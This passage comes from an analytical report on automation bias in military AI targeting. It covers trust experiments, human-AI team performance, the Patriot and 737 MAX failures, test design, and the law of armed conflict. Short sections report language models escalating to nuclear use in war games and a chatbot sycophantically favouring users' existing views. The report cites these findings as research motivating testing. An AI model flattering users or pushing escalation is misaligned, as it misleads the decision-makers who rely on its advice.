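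Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system can do, however unsure people are of their own judgement. They are replying to the objection that unsure people can reasonably defer to a good system. In their example, a loan officer knows that a credit model was trained on few applicants with irregular incomes, but still accepts its rejection of one. The example is persuasive because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the model in this case. The pathologists' 38 mistakes are weaker evidence of excessive trust, since anyone who follows a generally good system will sometimes accept a wrong answer.

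The two forms of automation bias need different remedies. An analyst who never opened the satellite image needs a quicker way to check it, or a rule to look at it first. An analyst who saw delivery vans and a public entrance but still wrote "barracks" needs to learn where the software tends to be wrong. A log of which evidence each analyst opened can help distinguish the two. If analysts had no time to open anything, Jovchevski and colleagues would call the result misuse of the system, not automation bias. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can hide the real cause of an error, and that training, the usual response, does not address every cause.

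### AI experience in nine countries

Much of this research used small groups of students in one country. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023 preprint, published in 2024). Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training.

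Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. After receiving AI advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better calibrated.

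However, their main measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A person who changes 25% of their answers may be using good advice well. In this survey the researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so it should have been right about half the time, no better than chance. People who changed fewer answers would look wiser here even if they were just stubborn. The top of the curve is also based on few people, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1.

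Skill at the task also mattered. People who got all five practice aircraft wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. This time the researchers looked at responses to right and wrong advice separately, and used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

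Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both percentages are out of a total that includes rounds with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, which would mean that cadets were just as prone to algorithm aversion as the public. The published numbers give reason to doubt this measure. The study counts people as following advice only if they switched to it. The 702 members of the public had five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 45% of them, which makes roughly 1,580 easy rounds with advice. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, so it apparently includes those in which the advice agreed with the person's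 first answer. Someone who answered correctly, received advice that agreed and kept their answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets had studied AI and military decision-making, but they were also better at recognising the aircraft (77% correct in practice, against 52% for the public) and took the survey three years later, when chatbots were far more common. Only 45% of the cadets invited completed it. The adjusted comparison still favoured the cadets, but AI background made no significant difference in it, so it gives little support to the idea that lessons about AI caused the lower rate. A trial could test this by randomly choosing which cadets take the lessons first.

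Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested (8.5%) as for one described as still in training (4.6%), although the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right in the experiment. Kahn and colleagues see this difference as well-judged confidence, which it would be if the description were true. Officers who respond the same way could put too much trust in a system whose maker overstated its testing.

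Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*). Even a representative sample could not show how people behave in combat, because nobody dies from a wrong survey answer and the participants had no history with the adviser. An operator in the field may have watched the software be right for weeks, and a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with variable ones. The survey may therefore understate automation bias, but it may also overstate it, since a real operator can often look again or call a colleague. The survey did not test errors of omission, because everyone who could change an answer had first received advice.

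### Officers who trusted their own eyes

An Australian experiment came closer to a real firing decision. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol with a remote weapon. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger approached carrying an object such as a rifle or a camera, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those produced by image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

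The labels made no detectable difference, whether right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues think the participants were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels little weight. They point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

The participants could see the object for themselves, while an analyst looking down at a roof cannot see who works inside. The labels also named objects without recommending a shot. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect that would matter over thousands of decisions.

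Research on more senior officers has mostly measured attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a survey experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to study what affects officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that officers surveyed about a possible war with a major power questioned the merits of working with AI-enhanced machines. These doubts may not keep officers from following a system's mistakes, since Skitka's students followed an aid's mistakes even though they underrated it.

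### Whether people and AI do better together

Even a well-calibrated operator is useful only if the operator and the software make better decisions together than either would alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on this question. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

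*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses occurred in decision tasks, while working together improved content creation. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

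Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 420 newer papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of those working alone. But they performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results were better when people and AI worked on different subtasks, though this was a correlation and may have another cause.

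The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average cannot predict how one targeting cell will perform.

An average score can also hide a reviewer's value. A reviewer who wrongly rejects many real launchers may lower the team's average but still be worth having if they stop a strike on a school. A test should therefore compare analysts alone, the software alone and the two together, and report the most serious errors separately.

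### Which mistake is the greater danger?

People who worry most about automation bias argue that AI mistakes tend to look plausible, that hurried reviewers will miss them, and that nobody can undo a strike. The simulator experiment supports their concern, since participants followed most of the wrong directions even though reliable gauges were on the same screen.

Others think algorithm aversion gets too little attention. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their average performance. In the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues suggest that aversion gets less attention partly because people blame a harmful action more than a harmful failure to act.

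Counting errors cannot settle whether analysts trust a system too much or too little. Suppose software makes 1,000 strike recommendations, 950 of them right, and analysts accept 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. They reject 95 real targets and approve ten wrong ones. Wrongful rejections are more than nine times as common, but the ten wrongful approvals would do more harm if the targets are buildings that can be struck later, while the 95 rejections would do more harm if the targets are incoming missiles.

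Testers should also score trust in recommendations to strike separately from trust in advice to wait. An officer could trust the software too much in the first case and too little in the second, and a single trust score would average the two. Algorithm aversion can be dangerous, though people often treat it as the cautious mistake. A commander who dismisses a software warning that a target may be a school shows algorithm aversion and may kill children. In the Minab case, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the target records were out of date.

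### A test with planted errors

The test needs cases whose correct answers are known from a source outside the system, such as a recent visit to the building. Testers then add several kinds of error: a wrong label that the image contradicts, a launcher with no box around it, and an assurance of "no school within 500 metres" for a target beside a school. They should also include correct warnings, to see whether analysts dismiss them.

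Planted errors have to be rare enough that analysts do not start expecting them. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a medical experiment in which researchers made a quarter of a simulated system's recommendations wrong, aiming for enough errors to measure without making participants distrust the system. They used borderline decisions so that the errors looked realistic. If software is normally right 95% of the time, an error rate of one in four would make analysts suspicious.

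A test needs many cases when errors are rare. If analysts accept none of *n* planted errors, testers can be 95% confident that the true acceptance rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 5%, testers need about 60 planted errors if analysts accept none, or about 93 if they accept one. If 5% of cases contain an error, a test with 60 errors requires 1,200 cases. Twenty analysts could each review 60 cases, including three with planted errors, which would take each analyst 30 hours at half an hour per case. Testers need 60 errors of each kind, because catching wrong labels does not show that analysts would also notice missing labels.

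In some test cases, analysts should record an answer before they see the software's, and testers should hide that answer from the software. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's first leaning. If software with this tendency is given the analyst's answer, the two may agree only because the software adjusted its output to match. In the remaining cases, analysts should work as they normally would, since answering first can change how much they rely on the software.

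The command should decide before the test which results will block deployment, or it may be tempted to excuse a bad one afterwards. These five should be enough:

| Result | Why it should block deployment |
|---|---|
| Analysts accept wrong advice about as often as right advice | Their approval is not a check |
| The rate of accepting wrong strike recommendations could be above the agreed limit, allowing for chance | The test has not shown that the system is safe enough |
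| Analysts miss more protected sites with the software than without it | It makes the most serious error more likely |
| Analysts dismiss more correct warnings about civilians than the agreed limit | The warnings cannot count as a safeguard |
| Nobody catches one kind of planted error | Another step must catch it before the system is safe to use |

If the software alone does better than the analysts using it, the command should change what the analysts do, for example by sending them only cases for which they have separate evidence.

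The command should base the agreed limit on the number of wrong strikes it is prepared to risk. Suppose software makes 1,000 strike recommendations a day and 5% are wrong. If analysts accept 5% of the 50 wrong ones, they approve two or three wrong strikes every day. Limiting this to one a week would mean accepting no more than about 0.3% of wrong recommendations. To show that they meet that limit, analysts would have to reject every one of more than 1,000 planted errors. At three errors per analyst, the test would need about 350 analysts. If the software made 40 recommendations a day, analysts could accept about 7% of the wrong ones and still approve only one wrong strike a week, and a test with 42 planted errors could show that they meet this limit.

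## Training crews and testing them with the system

When nobody on a team catches a planted error, the command has to find out whether the training, the software or the time allowed was at fault. The US Army faced this problem with its Patriot crews after the 2003 shootdowns, and its psychologists wrote an unusually frank account of what followed.

### Operating the console and judging the system

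Patriot crews can learn procedures by repetition, such as starting the radar, loading codes and answering an alert within a set time. To judge the system's output, they also have to understand why the software labels a track as a missile, which aircraft it tends to misidentify, and what radio call or second radar could settle whether the label is right. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, warn that a trainee could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

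The Defense Science Board recommended adding surprises to the drills. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, think this is not enough, because the next war will bring different surprises. Crews that drill the Tornado's descent every month learn to recognise only that descent. A better exercise changes the aircraft, the fault and the missing information each time, and an expert then asks the crew why they believed the system's label. Psychologists call this kind of coached repetition deliberate practice. In Patriot units, Hawley and his colleagues mostly saw crews work through scenarios with nobody watching closely enough to correct them.

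Crews also need to know the software's weaknesses. Research reviewed by Hawley and colleagues suggests that people can manage imperfect automation if trainers explain beforehand where and why it fails, though an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time may be worse than none. In the case of the supposed barracks, analysts should learn that the software copies a building's use from a database and that some entries are ten years old, because an overall accuracy figure would not reveal either problem.

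In 2006 a US Patriot officer could qualify to control engagements after about eight months, as few as four of them with a unit. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months, and an American air traffic controller handling aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40 months. Israeli crew members also took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty immediately. The comparison doesn't include accident rates, so it doesn't show how much the extra months help.

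### Retraining the Patriot crews

In October 2004 Hawley's team reported on the shootdowns, and it then spent five years helping the air-defence branch act on the team's advice, as he recounts in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). The equipment changed first, with a new control, Weapon Safe, that required operators to consent to each engagement and replaced the improvised habit of putting launchers on standby. The Army also tried a larger control centre at battalion headquarters, like the one on an Aegis cruiser. Hawley took this as an admission that two people in a van could no longer run an air battle.

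In 2005 and 2006, a Patriot unit prepared to test software meant to correct the faults exposed in Iraq. Hawley reports that the soldiers completed their training events but missed the performance goals, and that planners rewrote much of the test to suit the crews' abilities. Simulated friendly-fire shootdowns like those of 2003 still happened far too often. The Government Accountability Office calls a test "hollow" when it meets the testing requirement but produces no knowledge about the system. In the Patriot test, poor preparation made it hard to tell whether a bad result came from the software or the crew.

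The Army's evaluators concluded that the training standard did not prepare operators for what the software required of them. The evaluators could require the equipment's manager to submit a plan for fixing problems, but believed they had no authority to require one from the commands responsible for training. The request to release the software mostly left out the human problems.

Hawley's team and the Air Defense School tried deliberate practice with soldiers from a working Patriot unit, who trained on simulators with expert operators as coaches. Hawley writes that the results were positive on every criterion, but he gives no scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Units then gained access to the simulators, but the coaching method, which he considered most important, got little follow-up. The Army also kept moving soldiers to new posts before they had mastered their current ones.

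According to Hawley, by 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, and trainees were learning how to question its labels. But courses were not much longer, and similar mistakes still happened when tests departed from the script. Hawley gives no count of these mistakes, so they may have become rarer.

*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a cheaper approach. The researchers gave soldiers invented air-defence problems on ordinary computers, without simulating any of Patriot's secret functions. Afterwards, the soldiers rated themselves significantly better in six of 11 areas. These self-ratings don't show whether the soldiers would catch more wrong labels, since people can feel more skilled without making better decisions.

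### What Boeing left out of the manual

Patriot crews knew that their system had an automatic mode, but pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know about MCAS, a function that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX after a short course on a computer, with no simulator session.

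In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 soon after it left Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times, but the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They didn't know the cause, but with help from a third pilot in the cockpit they cut power to the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely.

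The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and counter the movement. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement without the sensor failure that caused it, so the test pilots did not face the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude alerts that came with a real failure. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the outcome catastrophic.

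After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration told pilots to cut power to the motor. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so in March 2019, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail enough by hand. They restored the power, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died. Instructions alone could not make up for the design. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to act only once each time they indicated a problem, and regulators required simulator training.

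Targeting software can have hidden functions too. For example, a program that ranks targets might fall back on old records whenever its drone feed stops. Its operators need to know this, and a realistic test would cut both the feed and anything else that would fail with it, such as the radio link to the drone's crew.

### Do accidents begin when the software is bought?

Boeing's omission happened years before any pilot made a mistake, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that many military accidents blamed on crews also begin that early, in the way armed forces buy software. In the usual "waterfall" method, officials set the requirements at the start, a contractor builds the system, and operators first try it near the end, when changes are expensive. Confusing displays and known faults therefore stay in place, and designers do not learn how crews will use the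 equipment.

His clearest example is a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that failed in February 1991 to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had a timing error that grew the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. According to the General Accounting Office's 1992 report, the Army had also warned users about "very long run times" without telling them how long was too long.

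Ding also explains why the *Vincennes* had no display showing whether an aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar equipment, argued for one in the mid-1970s. His managers objected that screen space was limited, that more data might overload the crew, that the radar might make the reading unreliable, and that the Navy had not asked for the display. Navy officers met with RCA only once to discuss the requirements, for a few hours.

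The rival explanations predict different evidence. If acquisition was the main cause, investigators should find a fault that somebody knew about, or could easily have learned about from users, but that the acquisition process didn't fix. Perrow's normal-accident theory predicts a combination of events that nobody foresaw. High-reliability theory predicts that a better-run crew with the same equipment would have coped.

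Dhahran fits Ding's account best, because the fault was known and a correction existed. The loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's better, as Ding accepts, because designers would have struggled to foresee the false missile track. The *Vincennes* is a mixed case. The missing display supports Ding's account, but he also cites a report that one officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. Other Aegis crews used the same displays without shooting down an airliner.

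The *John S. McCain* collision is a problem for the high-reliability view, whose researchers often value experienced people's freedom to work around procedures. The ship's captain used the backup steering mode partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions, and this workaround removed a safeguard. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernised the controls. After the collision, crews overwhelmingly told the Navy that they preferred mechanical controls.

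Ding's example of success is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had built the flight-planning program with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the program, the unit fixed it within 12 hours using suggestions from the people planning the flights. This is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs, but weaker evidence about accidents, because nobody ran a comparable evacuation with software built the old way.

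Ding examines three accidents and one success, too few cases to show how often waterfall projects turn out safe. The explanations also overlap. Hawley, whose work supplies much of the Patriot evidence, calls the shootdowns normal accidents, criticises the waterfall method and writes that Patriot units are not high-reliability organisations. Acquisition best explains why a hazard stays in the equipment, while training, fatigue and chance help to explain why only some crews run into it.

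Designers should watch operators use an early version of the system before finalizing the layout, and should record any complaints they decide not to act on.

### Testing the whole team

A test of the software alone would miss most of these problems, so the test has to include the crew, their communications and the headquarters that gives them orders. It also has to surprise the crew. In 1988 the General Accounting Office found that Aegis crews could work out the direction, timing and type of simulated attacks, partly because other aircraft left the area just before an attack began.

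During a 2020 trial of IBCS, the Army's new air-defence network, testers jammed one of the crew's seven communications relays and had soldiers fire through debris, according to Army Times' *This Army battalion is rewriting how missile defense gets done* (2020). A harder trial, with enough relays jammed to cut the crew off, would be useful because poor communications contributed to the loss of both the Tornado and the F/A-18 shot down by the *Gettysburg*.

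For a targeting team, the conditions could look like this:

| Condition | How testers create it | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tempo | Send files at the planned wartime rate for several days and nights | Errors early and late in each shift |
| Stale data | Use old records of buildings that have since changed | How often the team asks for a new image |
| Jammed links | Cut contact with headquarters without warning | Time until the team uses its fallback procedure |
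| Unfamiliar setting | Give a team trained on desert images a crowded town | Change in its error rate |
| Planted fault | Freeze a video feed while the screen still looks live | Time until somebody notices |
| Software update | Change versions halfway through | Errors caused by habits from the old version |

Testers can insert wrong recommendations, as in a test of trust. They should also run the computers for as long as crews would in a war, which might have exposed the Dhahran fault. Once a team can handle each condition on its own, testers should combine several, because a jammed link is more dangerous when the records are stale and the analysts are tired. Teams that have not mastered the basics should train first, or the test will be of as little use as Patriot's.

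### How many trials are enough?

If a team fails at a true rate *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%. For large *n* this gives the same 3/*n* rule as for planted errors, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. Even that rate would mean a failure about every three days at the Iran war's average pace of 340 targets a day.

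Live weapons tests are much smaller than this. Breaking Defense's *IBCS Defeats 2 Missiles in Flight* (2020) reports two live tests in two weeks, each with two targets. The system shot down all four. The 3/*n* shortcut does not work for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate. The system also defeated hundreds of simulated missiles. Three hundred simulations without a failure would lower the bound to 1%, but only if the radar, the weather and the enemy behave as the simulator's programmers expected.

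The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but a crew with one wrong idea may repeat the same mistake. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per crew and *ρ* measures how alike one crew's results are. For the same total number of trials, testing many crews briefly therefore gives a tighter upper bound than testing a few crews at length. If *ρ* is 0.05, ten crews doing 300 trials each count as only about 190 independent trials, and 3,000 clean results give an upper bound of roughly 1.6%. A hundred crews doing 30 trials each count as about 1,220, which lowers the bound to 0.25%.

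Combat will also involve a different mix of cases than testing. Suppose a team fails in 0.1% of ordinary cases and 5% of cases with jammed links. If 1% of test cases involve jamming, the team's overall failure rate is about 0.15%. If 30% of wartime cases do, the rate is nearly 1.6%, about ten times as high, even though the team is no worse at handling either kind of case. Testers should therefore report a separate rate for each condition. The enemy will also look for tricks that testers didn't think of, so the command has to keep counting errors after deployment.

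An update partly resets the count of trials, because 3,000 trials with one version are weak evidence about the next. Testers can run the recorded cases through the new version overnight and start the human teams on those where the system's answers changed. They still need some fresh trials, since a new display can change what people do even when the answers stay the same.

### Language models in simulated crises

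Planning staff may also ask a language model how to respond to an enemy's move, and they can get different advice each time they ask the same question. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a deadline, so testers who ran only open-ended games would have thought it cautious.

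In 2025, researchers led by CSIS compared seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Some, including versions of Qwen and Llama, recommended escalation more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did, and the advice varied with the country receiving it. Replacing the model inside a planning tool could therefore change the tool's advice without changing its interface.

Work from 2024 is now mainly useful for its methods. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth measured how much the meaning of a model's answers changed between runs. For most of their models, rewording a question without changing its meaning could produce more inconsistency than the model's built-in random variation.

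The models in Payne's games played leaders, and a model advising a real officer may behave differently. People also take risks in games that they would avoid in a war. The results cannot predict how often a planning tool will give dangerous advice, but they are a good reason to test the exact version that staff will use, with deadlines, reworded questions and the countries swapped. Each test needs many runs, because a model that recommends a dangerous escalation 10% of the time will probably not do so in a single run, but has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 30.

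### Keeping the skills that software replaces

A team that passes its test may do worse a year later if the software handles most of its tasks. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off much of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well, but many had trouble tracking their position without the map display or recognising a failed instrument. Image analysts may likewise be most at risk of losing the ability to notice that something is wrong.

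A more recent warning comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. When working without AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so something other than the AI may have contributed to the decline.

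Regular manual practice is the obvious remedy. If analysts review one file in 20 without the software, and each of those takes twice as long, their total workload rises by 5%. Old files with known answers are best for this, because mistakes harm nobody and the command can see whether scores are falling. Beginners may need to learn to review files by hand first. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein's concern that software that filters information can prevent newcomers from learning the patterns experts use, but they treat the best order of training as an open question.

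### Who can act on a bad result?

Since 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence has required its main organisations to appoint responsible-AI senior officers. If these officers can only give advice, they will have the same problem as the evaluators who could not get Patriot's training changed. They need the power to hold back an update, take a crew off duty for retraining and demand a plan with dates from whoever runs the courses.

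The United States has been reducing independent oversight of weapons testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut of about half to the 94-person office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of major weapons. He argued that some of its work was redundant, and the armed services do run their own tests. But a service that wants a system quickly has a reason to excuse poor results, and a smaller office can challenge fewer of those excuses. Targeting specialists are also scarce, and the tests would need them to design realistic cases and play the analysts.

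### When early fielding is justified

Waiting can also kill people. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran the day after the Scud hit the barracks. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect systems, and it aims to put new models into use within 30 days of their public release. Early use also gives designers the feedback Ding wants them to have.

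A month is long enough for a serious first test. Ten teams working eight hours a day could finish 3,000 half-hour trials in 19 days. Ten teams are too few to support a claim of a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but they would probably expose the common faults.

There is a good case for fielding software early when the current method is clearly worse and people can correct the software's mistakes. A program that finds possible launchers in footage nobody would otherwise watch could help after a modest test, as long as analysts check each find and do not treat a lack of finds as evidence that an area is clear. A missile-warning program that only tells people to take shelter could also help after a modest test. There is much less reason to rush a program that recommends strikes on fixed buildings.

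Even in an emergency, the command should limit the system to the tasks it has tested, tell crews which tests it skipped and record every known error. Permission to use the system without full testing should expire on a fixed date unless new results justify renewing it. In 2006 Hawley's team faced what he calls "enormous pressure" to support the release of Patriot's new software on the promise that its problems would be fixed later, although the Army had not yet acted on similar problems from earlier tests and from Iraq. Crews must be able to work without the system if the permission lapses, so manual practice has to begin in the first week.

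## What law and policy require, and how failures are investigated

A crew has the same legal duties with or without the software. The law of armed conflict places these duties on the people who plan or order an attack, and those people cannot transfer them to a program. Policy adds rules about how armed forces test and use their systems, but the main American directive covers weapons rather than software that gives advice.

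### The duty to verify a target

The central text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimize, harm to civilians. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Under Article 52, attackers who are in doubt must presume that a school or house is serving its normal civilian purpose.

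More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. These three still have similar duties under customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says those rules include duties to verify targets, take precautions and cancel attacks. The US government has disputed the methods of the ICRC's study of customary law, but its Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions. Since 2023 the manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

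"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military and humanitarian considerations. An honest mistake does not necessarily break the law, because the test is what an officer could reasonably have known before the attack. A software recommendation is only one source of information, and Britain declared when it ratified the protocol that commanders have to decide on "information from all sources which is reasonably available to them".

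Suppose a program labels a clothing workshop a barracks with 96% confidence. The law sets no confidence level at which an officer may stop checking. The officer has to consider what other information could settle the question in the time available. Taking a new photograph is usually feasible when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, but not when it is a missile one minute away.

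Software can also make more precautions feasible. If a command has a program that can compare ten years of satellite images in a minute, it can hardly argue that it had no time to compare them. The duty to cancel an attack continues after approval. If the program finds a school listing for the target while a ship's crew is preparing to fire, somebody has to be able to tell the crew.

### Are the existing duties enough?

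The ICRC says decision-support systems should help people reach their own judgement, not replace it, even if that means slowing down. It wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but for decision support it has mainly recommended safeguards. According to Brian Hudson in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), these include reviews after an operation, and retesting or suspending a system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality.

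Other lawyers think the present law already covers new technology. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that the rules on targeting already prohibit careless use of autonomous weapons and that a ban would be premature. The argument is at least as strong for decision support, because a person still decides on the attack and has to comply with Article 57. American diplomats have also said for years that existing law is adequate.

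Minab partly supports both sides. The law already required staff to verify the target, so one more general duty would have added little. But it is hard to judge what is "feasible" at two in the morning with hundreds of files waiting. Under a specific rule, such as a ban on striking a fixed building without an image less than 30 days old, staff would have known in advance which check they could not skip. Such a rule would be rigid, since cloud may hide a site for weeks, so it would need an exception that a named officer has to sign.

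Hudson proposes a different rule, under which credible evidence of grave harm to civilians would require the military to suspend the system in comparable missions. Independent reviewers would examine the data and approvals, and the public would get an explanation. The rule resembles the "error budget" that software engineers sometimes use. When a service fails more often than they have agreed to tolerate, they stop new releases until they have found and fixed the cause.

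An enemy could exploit such a rule by inventing casualties, and a suspension might push staff back to a slower, more error-prone method. The words "credible" and "comparable" limit both dangers. After a strike on a school in a fixed compound, for example, the military could stop using the software to recommend buildings as targets and keep using it to warn of missiles.

Article 36 of the protocol requires its members to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" before using it, but it is unclear, and disputed, whether software that only gives advice counts as one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to treat such software as one. A review would force lawyers to ask early what evidence the system shows, instead of first encountering the system during a campaign.

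### Directive 3000.09 and its gap

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that a person can exercise this judgment without controlling the weapon manually, for example by assessing the area and deciding to deploy a weapon that then works by itself.

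Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon twice, before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. Software that recommends targets to a person needs neither approval, even if it recommends a thousand targets to hurried officers. The law of war and the Pentagon's AI principles still apply to this software, but they do not require the same senior review.

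Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 did not close the gap. It stressed that "speed wins" and ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Such contracts remove the supplier's own restrictions, leaving the law and the Pentagon's internal rules as the main limits. The decision in March to make Maven a permanent programme gave it lasting funding, but it was a budget decision and did not establish that the system is safe.

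On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone citing the 2023 text should first check whether a revision has replaced it. An earlier law requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of any change.

The defence act for fiscal 2026, which is already law, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive. It also requires a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and an assessment of every major AI system by January 2028. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year, which easily includes Maven. But the Pentagon wants to field new models within 30 days of their release, so Maven could change models several times before its first required assessment. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a specialised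 tool with 40 users might never be assessed, even if its advice is more dangerous.

### What Congress may add

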